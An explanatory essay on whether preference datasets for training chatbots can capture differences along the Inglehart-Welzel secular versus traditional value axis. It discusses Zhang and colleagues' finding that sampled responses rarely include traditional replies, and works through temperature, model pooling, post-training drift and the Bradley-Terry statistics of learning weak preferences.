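# Whether preference datasets can represent global cultural values such as secular versus traditional orientation

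## Preference datasets and the secular versus traditional axis

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, the messages people type to a language model, each with several responses and a record of which response a person preferred. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. It can then write fluently on almost any subject, but it has no particular tendency to answer the way the person asking would like. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use preference datasets to help give their models that tendency.

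People's preferences among answers can reflect taste, such as in length or tone, or values, such as how much weight religion or parental authority deserves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether preference datasets can represent differences in values. The researchers, most of them at Meta, posted the paper in July 2025 and published it the following year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They object to the usual practice because, if all the responses on offer lean the same way on some value, people's choices among them cannot show who would have preferred the other side. To test this, they used an axis from political science that runs from traditional to secular-rational values.

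### From choices to training data

A prompt may come from the annotator (the person who will choose between responses, usually for pay), from a working chatbot's logs, or from a list that researchers drew up. One or more language models then generate responses. The annotator reads a candidate set of usually two to four responses and marks the best. Choosing one response out of four shows that the annotator ranked it above the other three, but not how they ranked those three or how they would rank responses that a model could have generated but did not.

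Most developers produce the candidate responses by temperature sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, while at one, it picks each word with the probability it assigned. To get a set of four candidates, developers run this process four times, with one model or several. The runs are independent, and no step checks whether the four responses together cover the answers that different people might want.

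Developers can train a language model on the collected choices in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on the chosen responses so that it imitates them. Developers can also use the choices to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict which response people will prefer and can then score new responses. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates new responses and receives a score for each, often from a reward model. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) directly raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

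For a long time, developers mostly wanted one model that would please people on average. Researchers in pluralistic alignment want models to accommodate conflicting preferences. Some propose fitting the model to each user. Others would combine people's preferences using rules from voting theory, or match the spread of a model's answers to the spread of opinion in a population. Zhang and colleagues point out that all these proposals need data that show how people's preferences differ.

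### HH and PRISM

In 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released HH (for "helpful and harmless"), the older of two earlier preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in it, all in English, from 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the choices. Each prompt went to a single annotator. The released data also omit who made each choice, so HH cannot be used to study differences between people. A researcher could find that some choices favoured a religious reply and others a secular one, but could not tell whether two different groups of people made them.

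PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links every choice to the person who made it. Its 1,500 annotators wrote their own prompts, with an emphasis on topics where values diverge, and the responses came from 21 language models. A subset of 473 annotators in the United States and Britain matches the population on age, gender and ethnicity. The median annotator held six conversations and made 19 choices. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, fewer than HH, and about 99 percent of it is in English.

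PRISM's candidate responses came from different models only in the first turn of a conversation, where each was drawn independently at a temperature of one. From the second turn on, all the candidates came from the model the annotator had preferred in the first. The range of 21 models therefore adds variety among the candidates only in the first turn, and Zhang and colleagues used only that turn in their experiments.

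They chose PRISM for those experiments because it left the fewest alternative explanations for a failure to find traditional preferences. With HH, the cause might have been a small and unrepresentative group of annotators. With a safety dataset, the conversations might seldom have touched on subjects where values diverge. PRISM has a broad group of people discussing contested subjects, so a failure there suggests that the responses are the cause.

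### How Inglehart and Welzel built the axes

The measure comes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of adults in repeated rounds, called waves, since 1981. Political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the association behind the survey, and his colleague Christian Welzel reduced its several hundred questions to two value axes. Each axis is a scale between two opposed orientations, called poles.

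The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, describe traditional societies as those where people stress the tie between parents and children, defer to authority, hold to absolute moral standards, take strong pride in the nation, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People in secular-rational societies take the opposite position on each of these. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People near the survival pole put economic and physical security first and are less trusting of strangers and less tolerant of outsiders, while those near the self-expression pole care more about autonomy, participation and quality of life.

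Ten questions are enough to reproduce both axes, five for each. The table lists the five that define the secular-rational versus traditional axis. The correlations come from *World Value Survey Data*, a note on the selection of survey variables, and show how closely each question followed the axis across 65 societies in the 1990s. The averages come from *Joint modelling of national cultures accounting for within and between-country heterogeneity* (Vinciotti, De Benedictis and Wit, 2023), which used the seventh wave, with interviews from 2017 to 2021 in 84 countries and an average of 1,740 respondents per country.

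| Question | Answer scale | Correlation with the axis | Lowest and highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | 0.91 | 2.8 and 9.9 |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | five-point index: obedience and religious faith against independence and determination | 0.88 | 2.2 and 4.2 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 0.78 | 1.4 and 8.4 |
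| How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | 0.78 | 1.1 and 2.2 |
| Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | 1 (good), 2 (don't mind), 3 (bad) | 0.72 | 1.1 and 2.8 |

For the child-rearing index, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list. The index adds one point each for independence and determination and subtracts one each for obedience and religious faith, so it has five possible values. The five questions for the survival versus self-expression axis cover happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government.

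To get from ten questions to two axes, Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis. The method starts from a regularity in the country averages: where people rate God as very important, they also tend to reject abortion, to want obedient children and to express national pride. If several questions rise and fall together in this way, a single underlying quantity can stand in for them. In symbols, for country *c* and question *q*,

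z(c, q) = a(q) · T(c) + b(q) · S(c) + e(c, q).

Here z is the country's average answer, measured as a distance from the average of all countries. T and S are the country's positions on the two axes. The weights a and b, called loadings, measure how strongly each axis is related to that question, and they are the same for every country. The last term, e, is the part of z that the two positions don't explain. The computation finds the positions and loadings that best reproduce how the answers vary together.

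Many pairs of axes fit equally well, because rotating a pair around its centre does not reduce its accuracy. Varimax rotation picks the orientation in which each question loads heavily on one axis and lightly on the other. This makes the axes easy to read, but researchers still name them by interpreting the questions that group together.

Squaring the correlation between a question and an axis gives the share of the variance between countries on that question that the axis explains. The share is about 83 percent for the importance of God and about 52 percent for respect for authority. Over all ten questions, the two axes together explain roughly 70 percent of the variance between countries. That figure is high partly because the ten questions were chosen to represent the two axes well. In Inglehart's earlier analysis of more than twenty questions, the share was just over half. *Cultural prerequisites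 of socioeconomic development* analyzed 64 questions and some 477,000 individual responses, and its first two components explained 37 percent of the variance that the questions had in common. Those components are not identical to the Inglehart-Welzel axes, and the analysis uses individual answers, which vary far more than national averages. Even so, its lower figure is a reason not to read the 70 percent as a share of everything people value.

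The axes have held up well as a description of countries. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found the same two axes after adding further waves, which included 23 countries missing from the first analysis. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report that a country's score on the secular-rational versus traditional axis in one wave correlates at 0.92 with its score in the next. They also compared the survey with the European Social Survey and found that the two surveys' figures for the share of people who never or practically never attend religious services correlated at 0.97 across 22 societies. Countries also differ widely, with the share of people who call God very important in their lives ranging from 98 percent in the most traditional countries to 3 percent in the most secular.

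The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map plots each country's position on both axes, with secular-rational values at the top and self-expression values on the right. On the 2023 version, Sweden is far toward the upper right. Japan is at least as secular but much nearer the middle of the horizontal axis. Jordan is at the lower left, with strong traditional and survival values, like the African-Islamic group as a whole, which *Cultural values and digital gap* describes as high on both. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, picked these three countries and six others because they lie on the outer edge of the map. Rich countries tend toward the top right, but Inglehart and Welzel found the United States more traditional than its wealth would predict. An eighth wave of interviews began in January 2024, with fieldwork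 planned until 2026, so the positions may shift somewhat.

The theory behind the map, from Inglehart and Welzel, is that industrialization moves societies from traditional to secular-rational values, and that the later growth of a service and knowledge economy moves them toward self-expression. The World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls the overall movement an "emancipatory moral progression", which implies that people at the traditional pole are behind. One can use the axes without accepting that judgement, and anyone who wants a dataset to represent both poles should do so.

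### A minimum test

Zhang and colleagues use the two axes to establish a negative result, without claiming that they cover all human values. Preference datasets ought "at a minimum" to let a model learn where people stand on dimensions this broad, which also correlate with familiar political divides. If a dataset fails there, it is hard to see how it could capture narrower or less familiar differences. Passing would show only that a dataset can represent these two axes. It might still fail to represent, say, attitudes to caste or to the duties of hospitality.

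Chatbot users also gave some support to the choice of axes. Before the main study, a survey in which 15,000 people chose among replies to everyday prompts, the team recruited about 200 people in each of the survey's five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States) through Remesh, an online platform where participants can write answers and vote on each other's. The participants judged ready-made responses to ten prompts. The responses varied along one of four dimensions: the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles and the family. Anyone who liked none of the responses could describe a better one. For four more prompts, the participants wrote the reply they would have wanted, and the researchers sorted these replies by the values they reflected. The Inglehart-Welzel axes best distinguished people's preferences. The researchers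 acknowledge that the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the exercise would have missed any value that appeared in neither the ready-made responses nor the participants' own texts.

It was sensible to check, because people's answers to a values survey may not predict which chatbot replies they prefer. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and the respondent's country, while the prompts in the main study include requests for productivity hacks and a funny wedding toast. Someone who never prays may still like a toast full of respect for tradition. A person's position on the axis probably correlates with their taste in replies, but only data on replies can show how strongly. The axes also summarize differences between national averages, whereas a preference dataset has to capture differences between individuals, often within the same country.

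The secular versus traditional axis covers more than religion. Three of its five questions don't mention faith, and a reply can lean toward the traditional pole by advising deference to a parent or appealing to national pride. Religion is still the clearest illustration, and it is the one Zhang and colleagues use.

### The argument, step by step

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people who send this message would find comfort in a reply that affirms their beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength." Others would find that presumptuous and prefer something like "Remember that healing takes time." Nothing in the message shows which reply the user would prefer. To serve both groups, a developer needs data showing that both preferences exist and, if the model is to adapt to individuals, who holds which.

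1. People differ in whether they want a religious or a secular reply to such a message.
2. Standard training methods learn about this difference from annotators' choices within candidate sets.
3. An annotator can choose only a response that the candidate set contains.
4. The candidates are independent draws from language models. If the models seldom generate religious replies to this message, most candidate sets contain secular replies only.
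5. Faced with such a set, a devout annotator and a secular one both choose a secular reply. They may choose different ones, but on other grounds, such as length, warmth or practical detail.
6. Their choices therefore carry no information about who would have preferred a religious reply, and a model that trains on them cannot learn it.

Recruiting annotators from many countries and faiths brings in people with different preferences, but a dataset can record those differences only if the responses annotators compare differ on the relevant values. Efforts to make preference datasets more representative had gone mostly into recruiting diverse annotators, and PRISM is the best example.

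In the survey behind the axes, respondents rate how important God is in their lives on a scale from one to ten, so a believer in Jordan and an atheist in Sweden can each find a number that fits. In a preference dataset, a language model generates new answer options for every prompt, and they may all fall between one and three on that scale. Survey researchers have studied for decades how the options offered shape the opinions they measure. Zhang and colleagues observe that the builders of preference datasets had largely overlooked this problem, although the models that generate their options may have biases of their own.

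Suppose a model gives a religious reply to the bereavement message once in fifty draws. The chance that a set of four candidate replies contains at least one religious reply is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. An annotator who makes 19 choices, the median in PRISM, would see a religious reply next to a secular one only once or twice, even if every prompt were of this sort. That is too few to distinguish a settled preference from a passing liking for one particular sentence. A larger dataset would contain more such sets, which helps in learning about a population as a whole, but their share would stay at 8 percent, and the other 92 percent, which contain only secular replies, would still shape the training.

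The last step, that a model *cannot* learn the preference, needs a qualification, because two secular replies rarely fall at exactly the same point on the axis. One may suggest spending time with family and another seeing a therapist, and a traditional annotator might lean slightly toward the former. In that case, the choices contain a faint signal, mixed with everything else that makes one reply better than another. Finding out whether a model can learn from that signal requires an experiment.

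There are also ways around the bottleneck. If a grieving user mentions that the funeral was at her church, the model is more likely to give a religious reply. Such prompts help show what people want when they state their beliefs, but they help less with the many messages that don't mention beliefs. Annotators can also give written feedback, which PRISM generally collected once per conversation. An annotator who wanted a reply to mention prayer could have said so there. But standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO work from the chosen and rejected responses, so a written complaint that no reply mentioned prayer would not affect training.

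The argument depends most on its fourth step, which reasoning about survey design cannot settle. If language models produced religious and secular replies in comparable numbers, ordinary sampling would show annotators both often enough, and the objection would no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 models and found that, in English, all of them leaned secular.

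## Why sampled responses cluster at the secular end

The 21 models included commercial systems, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Zhang and colleagues drew up 60 prompts like those people send to chatbots every day, including "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a catchy headline for a blog post about Miami. Few of the prompts touch on religion or politics. Each model replied in its own words, as it would to an ordinary user.

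### Placing a reply on the axis

A free reply has no set position on the axis, so the researchers compared it with a reference reply. They had prepared three short replies to each prompt, one at each pole and a "balanced" one in between. For about 70 percent of the prompts, these replies differed along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read the prompt, a definition of the two poles, the balanced reply and the model's reply, then picked which of the two replies was more secular-rational. The model scored 1 if its reply was more secular, 0 if it was more traditional, and 0.5 for a tie. Its average score over all prompts gave its position on the axis. The researchers repeated this 20 times per model, sampling new replies each time at a temperature of 1.

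*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that LLM judges tend to favour one answer position regardless of content, so the judge read every pair in both orders. When the two readings conflicted, the researchers kept the one to which GPT-4o had assigned the higher probability. On the prepared replies, which the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge agreed with the labels 80 to 84 percent of the time on the secular versus traditional axis, depending on the language, and 88 to 91 percent of the time on the other axis.

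In English, nearly all the scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, which suits only about 41 percent of the people in the main survey. For a preference dataset, a model's average position matters less than its coverage, which is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response at a given pole. In sets of four responses from the same model, coverage averaged 15 percent for the traditional pole and 30 percent for the survival pole.

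A coverage of 15 percent implies that between about 4 and 15 percent of the models' replies were traditional. The share is lowest if every reply had the same probability *p* of being traditional. Coverage would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, which equals 15 percent when *p* is about 4 percent. The share is highest if the models gave a traditional reply every time to 15 percent of the prompts and never to the rest.

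The second case would be worse for a preference dataset, even though it has more traditional replies. Every covered set would contain four traditional replies, so the annotator would again have no secular alternative to compare them with. At most 15 percent of sets could therefore offer a choice between the two poles.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge was only 80 percent accurate, but random errors would have raised the measured coverage. If it had labeled one secular reply in five as traditional, then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, of all-secular sets of four would have been counted as containing a traditional reply. Measured coverage was 15 percent, so the judge must have made this error much less often on the models' own replies. It may also have labeled some traditional replies as secular, in which case true coverage is higher than 15 percent. The published accuracy figures don't separate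 the two kinds of error.

The judge also had to label one of the two replies more secular-rational even when neither had anything to do with the axis, unless its two readings were exactly equal, which produced a tie. An account of the Normans can be written without expressing any view on religion or parental authority. But the judge's instructions described secular-rational values partly as placing less emphasis on both, so a neutral reply may well have counted as secular. For their later training experiments, the researchers allowed the judge to mark the axis as irrelevant. Length may also have mattered. The balanced replies were two or three sentences long, while the models could write much more and so had more room for phrases about inclusion or personal choice.

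For these reasons, the evidence that the models seldom gave traditional replies is stronger than the evidence that they promoted secular ones. The argument about preference datasets depends only on the first claim, because an annotator who would have liked a traditional reply can't choose one if all four replies are neutral or secular.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help much

One possible remedy is to make sampling more random by raising the temperature. Sampling at a temperature of τ raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a reply to a grieving user has reached the words "You might find comfort in", and the model gives "talking" 45 times the probability of "prayer" as the next word. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio grows to 2,025. At one, it stays at 45, and at 1.5 it shrinks to about 13.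 A higher temperature therefore makes the religious continuation more likely at this point in the sentence.

However, raising the temperature affects every word of the reply. It also makes thousands of words that don't fit the context more likely, so the text may become incoherent before its values have spread very far. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Peeperkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that raising the temperature was only weakly related to readers' judgments of a text's novelty, and more strongly related to incoherence. Most of the words that do fit lead to the same advice in a different form. The alternatives to "talking" include "speaking", "sharing" and "memories" as well as "prayer". One word also seldom determines the orientation of a whole reply, since a sentence that mentions prayer can go on to recommend meditation or a long walk instead.

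Some sampled sets are very uniform. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's replies at a temperature of one began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. All four of Qwen2.5 72B's replies began "Of course! I'm here to chat and help". An annotator choosing among these can express a preference about phrasing and little else.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled at lower temperatures, down to zero, and found that coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. They did not test temperatures above one. At one, the sample reflects any skew in the model's probabilities unchanged.

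### Why pooling models adds little

Developers can also draw each candidate from a different model, as in PRISM's first turns. (PRISM's 21 models were an earlier group than the 21 in this evaluation.) If four models give traditional replies with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, coverage is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄).

If four models give a traditional reply with probabilities of 2, 3, 5 and 6 percent, and each is sampled once, the chance of getting at least one traditional reply is 15.1 percent. Four samples from a single model with a probability of 4 percent give practically the same chance. Pooling models helps when at least one differs sharply from the others. If three models stay at 4 percent and the fourth gives a traditional reply half the time, the chance rises to 56 percent. None of the 21 models differed this sharply from the others in English.

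*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist even in Chinese models. It also cites two studies, with tens of thousands of participants from dozens of countries, in which OpenAI's GPT models answered questionnaires more like people from Western countries than like people from elsewhere. One of the studies used the World Values Survey.

The similarity between models may extend well beyond values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users, none with a single correct answer, and found that different models often gave strikingly similar replies. Its best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time", for which it reports that many models' replies fell into two clusters.

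A later re-analysis weakens that evidence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) labelled each metaphor by what it compared time to, and the labels contradicted the original description of two clusters. They also objected that the original study compared the similarity of replies to one prompt with that of replies to unrelated prompts. Any two replies to the same question will share much of their subject matter and vocabulary, whoever writes them. This overlap accounted for much of the reported homogeneity, but some remained after the researchers allowed for it, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

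The dispute matters less for the secular versus traditional axis than it might seem. Two replies to a grieving user can differ in every sentence, one suggesting a support group and the other a journal, and still both leave out religion. Two nearly identical replies can differ only in a line about prayer. A general measure of textual similarity would misjudge both pairs on this axis. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed reference point on the axis, so their result does not depend on how similar the models are in other respects.

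### Other languages

In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models still leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, but less strongly and with more scatter. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values. The judge was about as accurate on the prepared Hindi replies as on the English ones, so judging errors are unlikely to explain this shift. But the prepared replies were professional translations, and the judge may have been less accurate on Hindi written by the models.

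The researchers' example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which they asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. In English it praised the encyclopedia for civic engagement, accessibility and inclusivity. In Hindi it stressed that Wikipedia removes economic barriers, saves time and provides neutral, accurate information. This is a fairly mild shift from self-expression toward survival values, and it has little to do with religion or authority.

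The cause of the shift is uncertain. One plausible reason is that a model's Hindi training text comes from different writers with different concerns. Another is that developers do most of the later training in English, so its effects carry over only partly to other languages. Either explanation would make the secular lean a product of particular training data rather than something inherent in language models. The researchers suggest that developers could use the difference by generating replies in one language and translating them into another, but they did not test this.

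### What training contributes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that much of the research on cultural bias attributes it to how models are trained. Early studies found that models tended to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. An obvious possible cause is the pretraining text, much of which comes from such societies. But a shortage of traditional material can't fully explain the bias, because the same models readily write traditional replies when a prompt asks for diverse values. Average coverage of the traditional pole then rises to 60 percent. It remains to be explained why the models so rarely draw on this knowledge by default.

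In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of models' stances in post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. They took two base models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and measured their stances repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from PRISM's prompts. One topic was abortion, which is also the subject of one of the five questions that define the secular versus traditional axis. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on the issue.

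Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, and any effect on values was incidental.

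This suggests one way models from different companies could become similar. Models trained on the same file of GPT-3.5 conversations each pick up some of GPT-3.5's stances. How much this contributed to the secular lean in the 21 models is unknown, since most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data.

Subsequent preference training on two widely used datasets, HH and UltraFeedback, usually left the stances close to where fine-tuning had put them. On abortion, for example, the smaller Llama model's neutral share fell by between 5 and 13 points under the three methods the researchers tried with UltraFeedback. On climate change, however, one method raised support by 27 points. The researchers think the stances usually moved little mainly because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets express much the same values and often differ only in style.

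In a dataset built to check this, one response in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive responses were chosen. When the opposing responses were chosen, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because fine-tuning had made the model unlikely to express opposition to begin with. Reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly moved the stances in either direction, because its standard form penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model. Loosening the penalty allowed somewhat larger shifts.

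A secular lean can therefore perpetuate itself. Developers sample candidate responses from a model that already has the lean, annotators' choices contain little information that could correct it, and developers then use the resulting model to generate candidates for the next dataset.

### Why the range of replies narrows

Preference training can reduce the variety in a model's responses without changing its typical stance, which removes the occasional traditional reply. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had been trained on human or AI preferences, and the other had not. In one task, the models simulated 150 participants, who each named twice the colour they associated with each of 199 words. A person's two answers for a word like "obligation" resemble each other more than they resemble another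 person's, which shows that individuals hold different associations. No model matched the human level of variety between individuals, even though the tests included temperatures as high as two and personas with an age, a home town and a job. The preference-trained models generally showed less variety than their partners.

Colours are very different from religion, but other work points to the same stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced replies that all meant the same thing. Some of this agreement is desirable, because many of those questions have one right answer. Liu also concluded that the narrowing lies in the probabilities a model has learned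 and not in how words are sampled from them, which fits the weak effect of temperature.

The narrowing is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the texts they are supposed to match, depending on the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

Annotators also contribute to the narrowing because they tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more preference data does not remove it, since a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce the same bias.

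A little algebra shows how such a taste can turn a modest lean into a strong one. Preference training typically maximizes a reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. Suppose annotators add a bonus of α · log *p* to a reply that the original model generates with probability *p*. Among replies that are otherwise equally good, training then moves the probabilities toward

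*p*^(1 + α/β),

rescaled so that they add up to one. This is the temperature formula again, with a setting below one, except that it now applies to whole replies and has become part of the model. If only two replies were possible, a secular one at 90 percent and a religious one at 10, and α equalled β, training would change the odds from 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. The religious reply would fall to about 1 percent, although no annotator had anything against it.

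This mechanism amplifies whichever reply was already the most common, and for everyday English prompts that is seldom a traditional one. Where the usual reply is religious, it would displace the secular alternatives in the same way.

### Newer models and questionnaire answers

The models in the evaluation date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced most of them. In mid-2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. Most reportedly came out on the self-expression side, but far apart from one another. This agrees with the earlier evaluation on the self-expression axis but seems to contradict its description of models as all behaving alike. An earlier study by Tao and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues cite, similarly found that OpenAI's GPT models leaned consistently toward self-expression but varied considerably between secular and traditional values.

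The two methods measure different things, however. A questionnaire raises a subject and requires an answer, while an open-ended prompt lets the model avoid the subject. A model might rate the importance of God at six out of ten when asked, yet never mention God to someone who is grieving. Some survey questions, such as those about national pride or raising children, also make little sense for a language model, which has no nationality or children, so its answer depends on whose role it takes. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that the values models express in surveys often differ from those in their ordinary replies, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason for scoring free text.

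Models' questionnaire answers are also unstable. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for an option's number instead of its full text. Average answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from zero to one.

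Including a neutral option in a questionnaire can matter even more. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues obtained a similar ranking of countries when they made the model choose a side, but when they added a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o selected it in every comparison. On a survey about God and abortion, models that differ only in how readily they choose the middle option could land far apart on the map.

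Instability also appears in tasks that don't ask about values directly. In another of their experiments, models rated pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, and the models' preferences changed when the instructions asked for reasons first. An LLM judge that compares chatbot replies could also be sensitive to its instructions. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using a fixed reference reply, presenting replies in both orders and checking against human labels, but they report results for only one wording of the judge's instructions in this evaluation.

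The scatter in The Economist's survey may therefore reflect real differences between newer models, or differences in how they handle a questionnaire. If some newer models really do give traditional replies to everyday prompts, pooling them with the others would raise a preference dataset's coverage, as the example with one dissenting model showed. Annotators compare replies and never see a model's questionnaire answers, so finding out whether they do would require a new round of open-ended prompts, scored in the same way.

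## What training can learn from responses that barely differ

When all the candidate replies are secular, an annotator with traditional values may still slightly prefer one, perhaps because it mentions family. Whether a model can learn anything from such choices depends partly on the number of comparisons. The standard statistical model of choice gives the number needed to detect a preference. It also explains how a preference for long or polished replies can be mistaken for a preference about values.

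### A model of how people choose

Reward models and DPO usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a score, and the probability that an annotator chooses response A over response B depends on the difference between their scores. For the secular versus traditional axis, one can split that difference into two parts:

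P(A over B) = σ(βd + γz).

Here d is how much more traditional A is than B, and z is the difference between them in everything else, such as length or warmth. The weights β and γ describe the annotator. β is positive if the annotator prefers traditional replies, negative if they prefer secular ones, and zero if they are indifferent. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

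Suppose A is religious, B is secular, d is 1 and the replies are equally good in other respects. An annotator with β = 0.5 then chooses the religious reply 62 percent of the time, and one with β = 2 chooses it 88 percent of the time. If the replies are equally secular, d is zero and β has no effect on the choice.

Statisticians measure how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity with Fisher information. If γ is known, the information about β is the sum of

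p(1 − p)d²

over all comparisons, where p is the probability of choosing A. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the general formula for reward models with many features and use it to select the pairs most worth an annotator's time. The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is roughly one divided by the square root of the information.

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the annotator is equally likely to choose either reply. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The term d² matters more for secular replies that differ only slightly. If one suggests time with family and the other a therapist, they might be a tenth as far apart on the axis as a religious reply and a secular one, and comparing them would then contribute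 about a hundredth as much information.

Moving the replies further apart raises d² but also makes the choice more predictable, which lowers p(1 − p). When the preference is weak, the increase in d² outweighs the drop in p(1 − p) over a wide range of distances. With β = 0.5, the information grows until d is almost 5, where the annotator picks the more traditional reply 92 percent of the time.

### How many comparisons it takes

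If d is 1 and p is close to 0.5, each comparison adds 0.25 to the information, so the standard error after *n* such comparisons is about 2/√*n*. The table applies this to the median annotator in PRISM (19 choices) and in Community Alignment (67 choices), a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected later. The shares of 15 and 60 percent are the average coverage of the traditional pole under ordinary sampling and under a prompt that asks for diverse values. All other comparisons have d = 0.

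| Comparisons per person | Share that offer both poles | Informative comparisons | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 19 | 60% | 11 | 0.59 |
| 67 | 15% | 10 | 0.63 |
| 67 | 60% | 40 | 0.32 |

With a standard error of 0.63, an estimate of β = 0.5 is compatible with values from about −0.7 to 1.7. At the low end, a person picks the secular reply two times in three, and at the high end, a person picks the traditional reply 85 percent of the time. A developer needs 64 informative comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.25, so that 0.5 lies two standard errors from zero. That means about 430 comparisons per person if 15 percent are informative, or 107 if 60 percent are. Even the better sampling method is therefore not enough to detect a mild preference in the median annotator, though it would usually reveal a strong one.

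The table somewhat overstates how much training can learn, because some of the covered sets contain only traditional replies. Annotators also usually pick one reply out of four. If only one of the four is traditional and the annotator has no strong preference, the choice adds about 0.19 to the information instead of 0.25.

Pooling people makes the problem much easier. If only 15 percent of comparisons are informative, a hundred annotators making 67 comparisons each would still produce about 1,000 informative ones, enough to estimate the group's average β with a standard error of 0.06. A dataset with low coverage can therefore show that one group leans more traditional than another, if it records each annotator's group. Without that record, opposite preferences cancel out. If half the annotators have β = 0.5 and the other half β = −0.5, the average is close to zero, which looks like indifference.

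An estimate near zero can also come from a lack of suitable comparisons, which is why *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) urges caution about treating observed choices as the true distribution of preferences.

### When values and polish go together

In practice γ is unknown too, and a developer has to estimate both weights from the same choices. This is harder if d and z are correlated. A correlation of ρ across the comparisons multiplies the information about β by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 percent of the information, which would raise the standard error from 0.63 to about 1.4. At a correlation of 1, no amount of data can separate the two weights.

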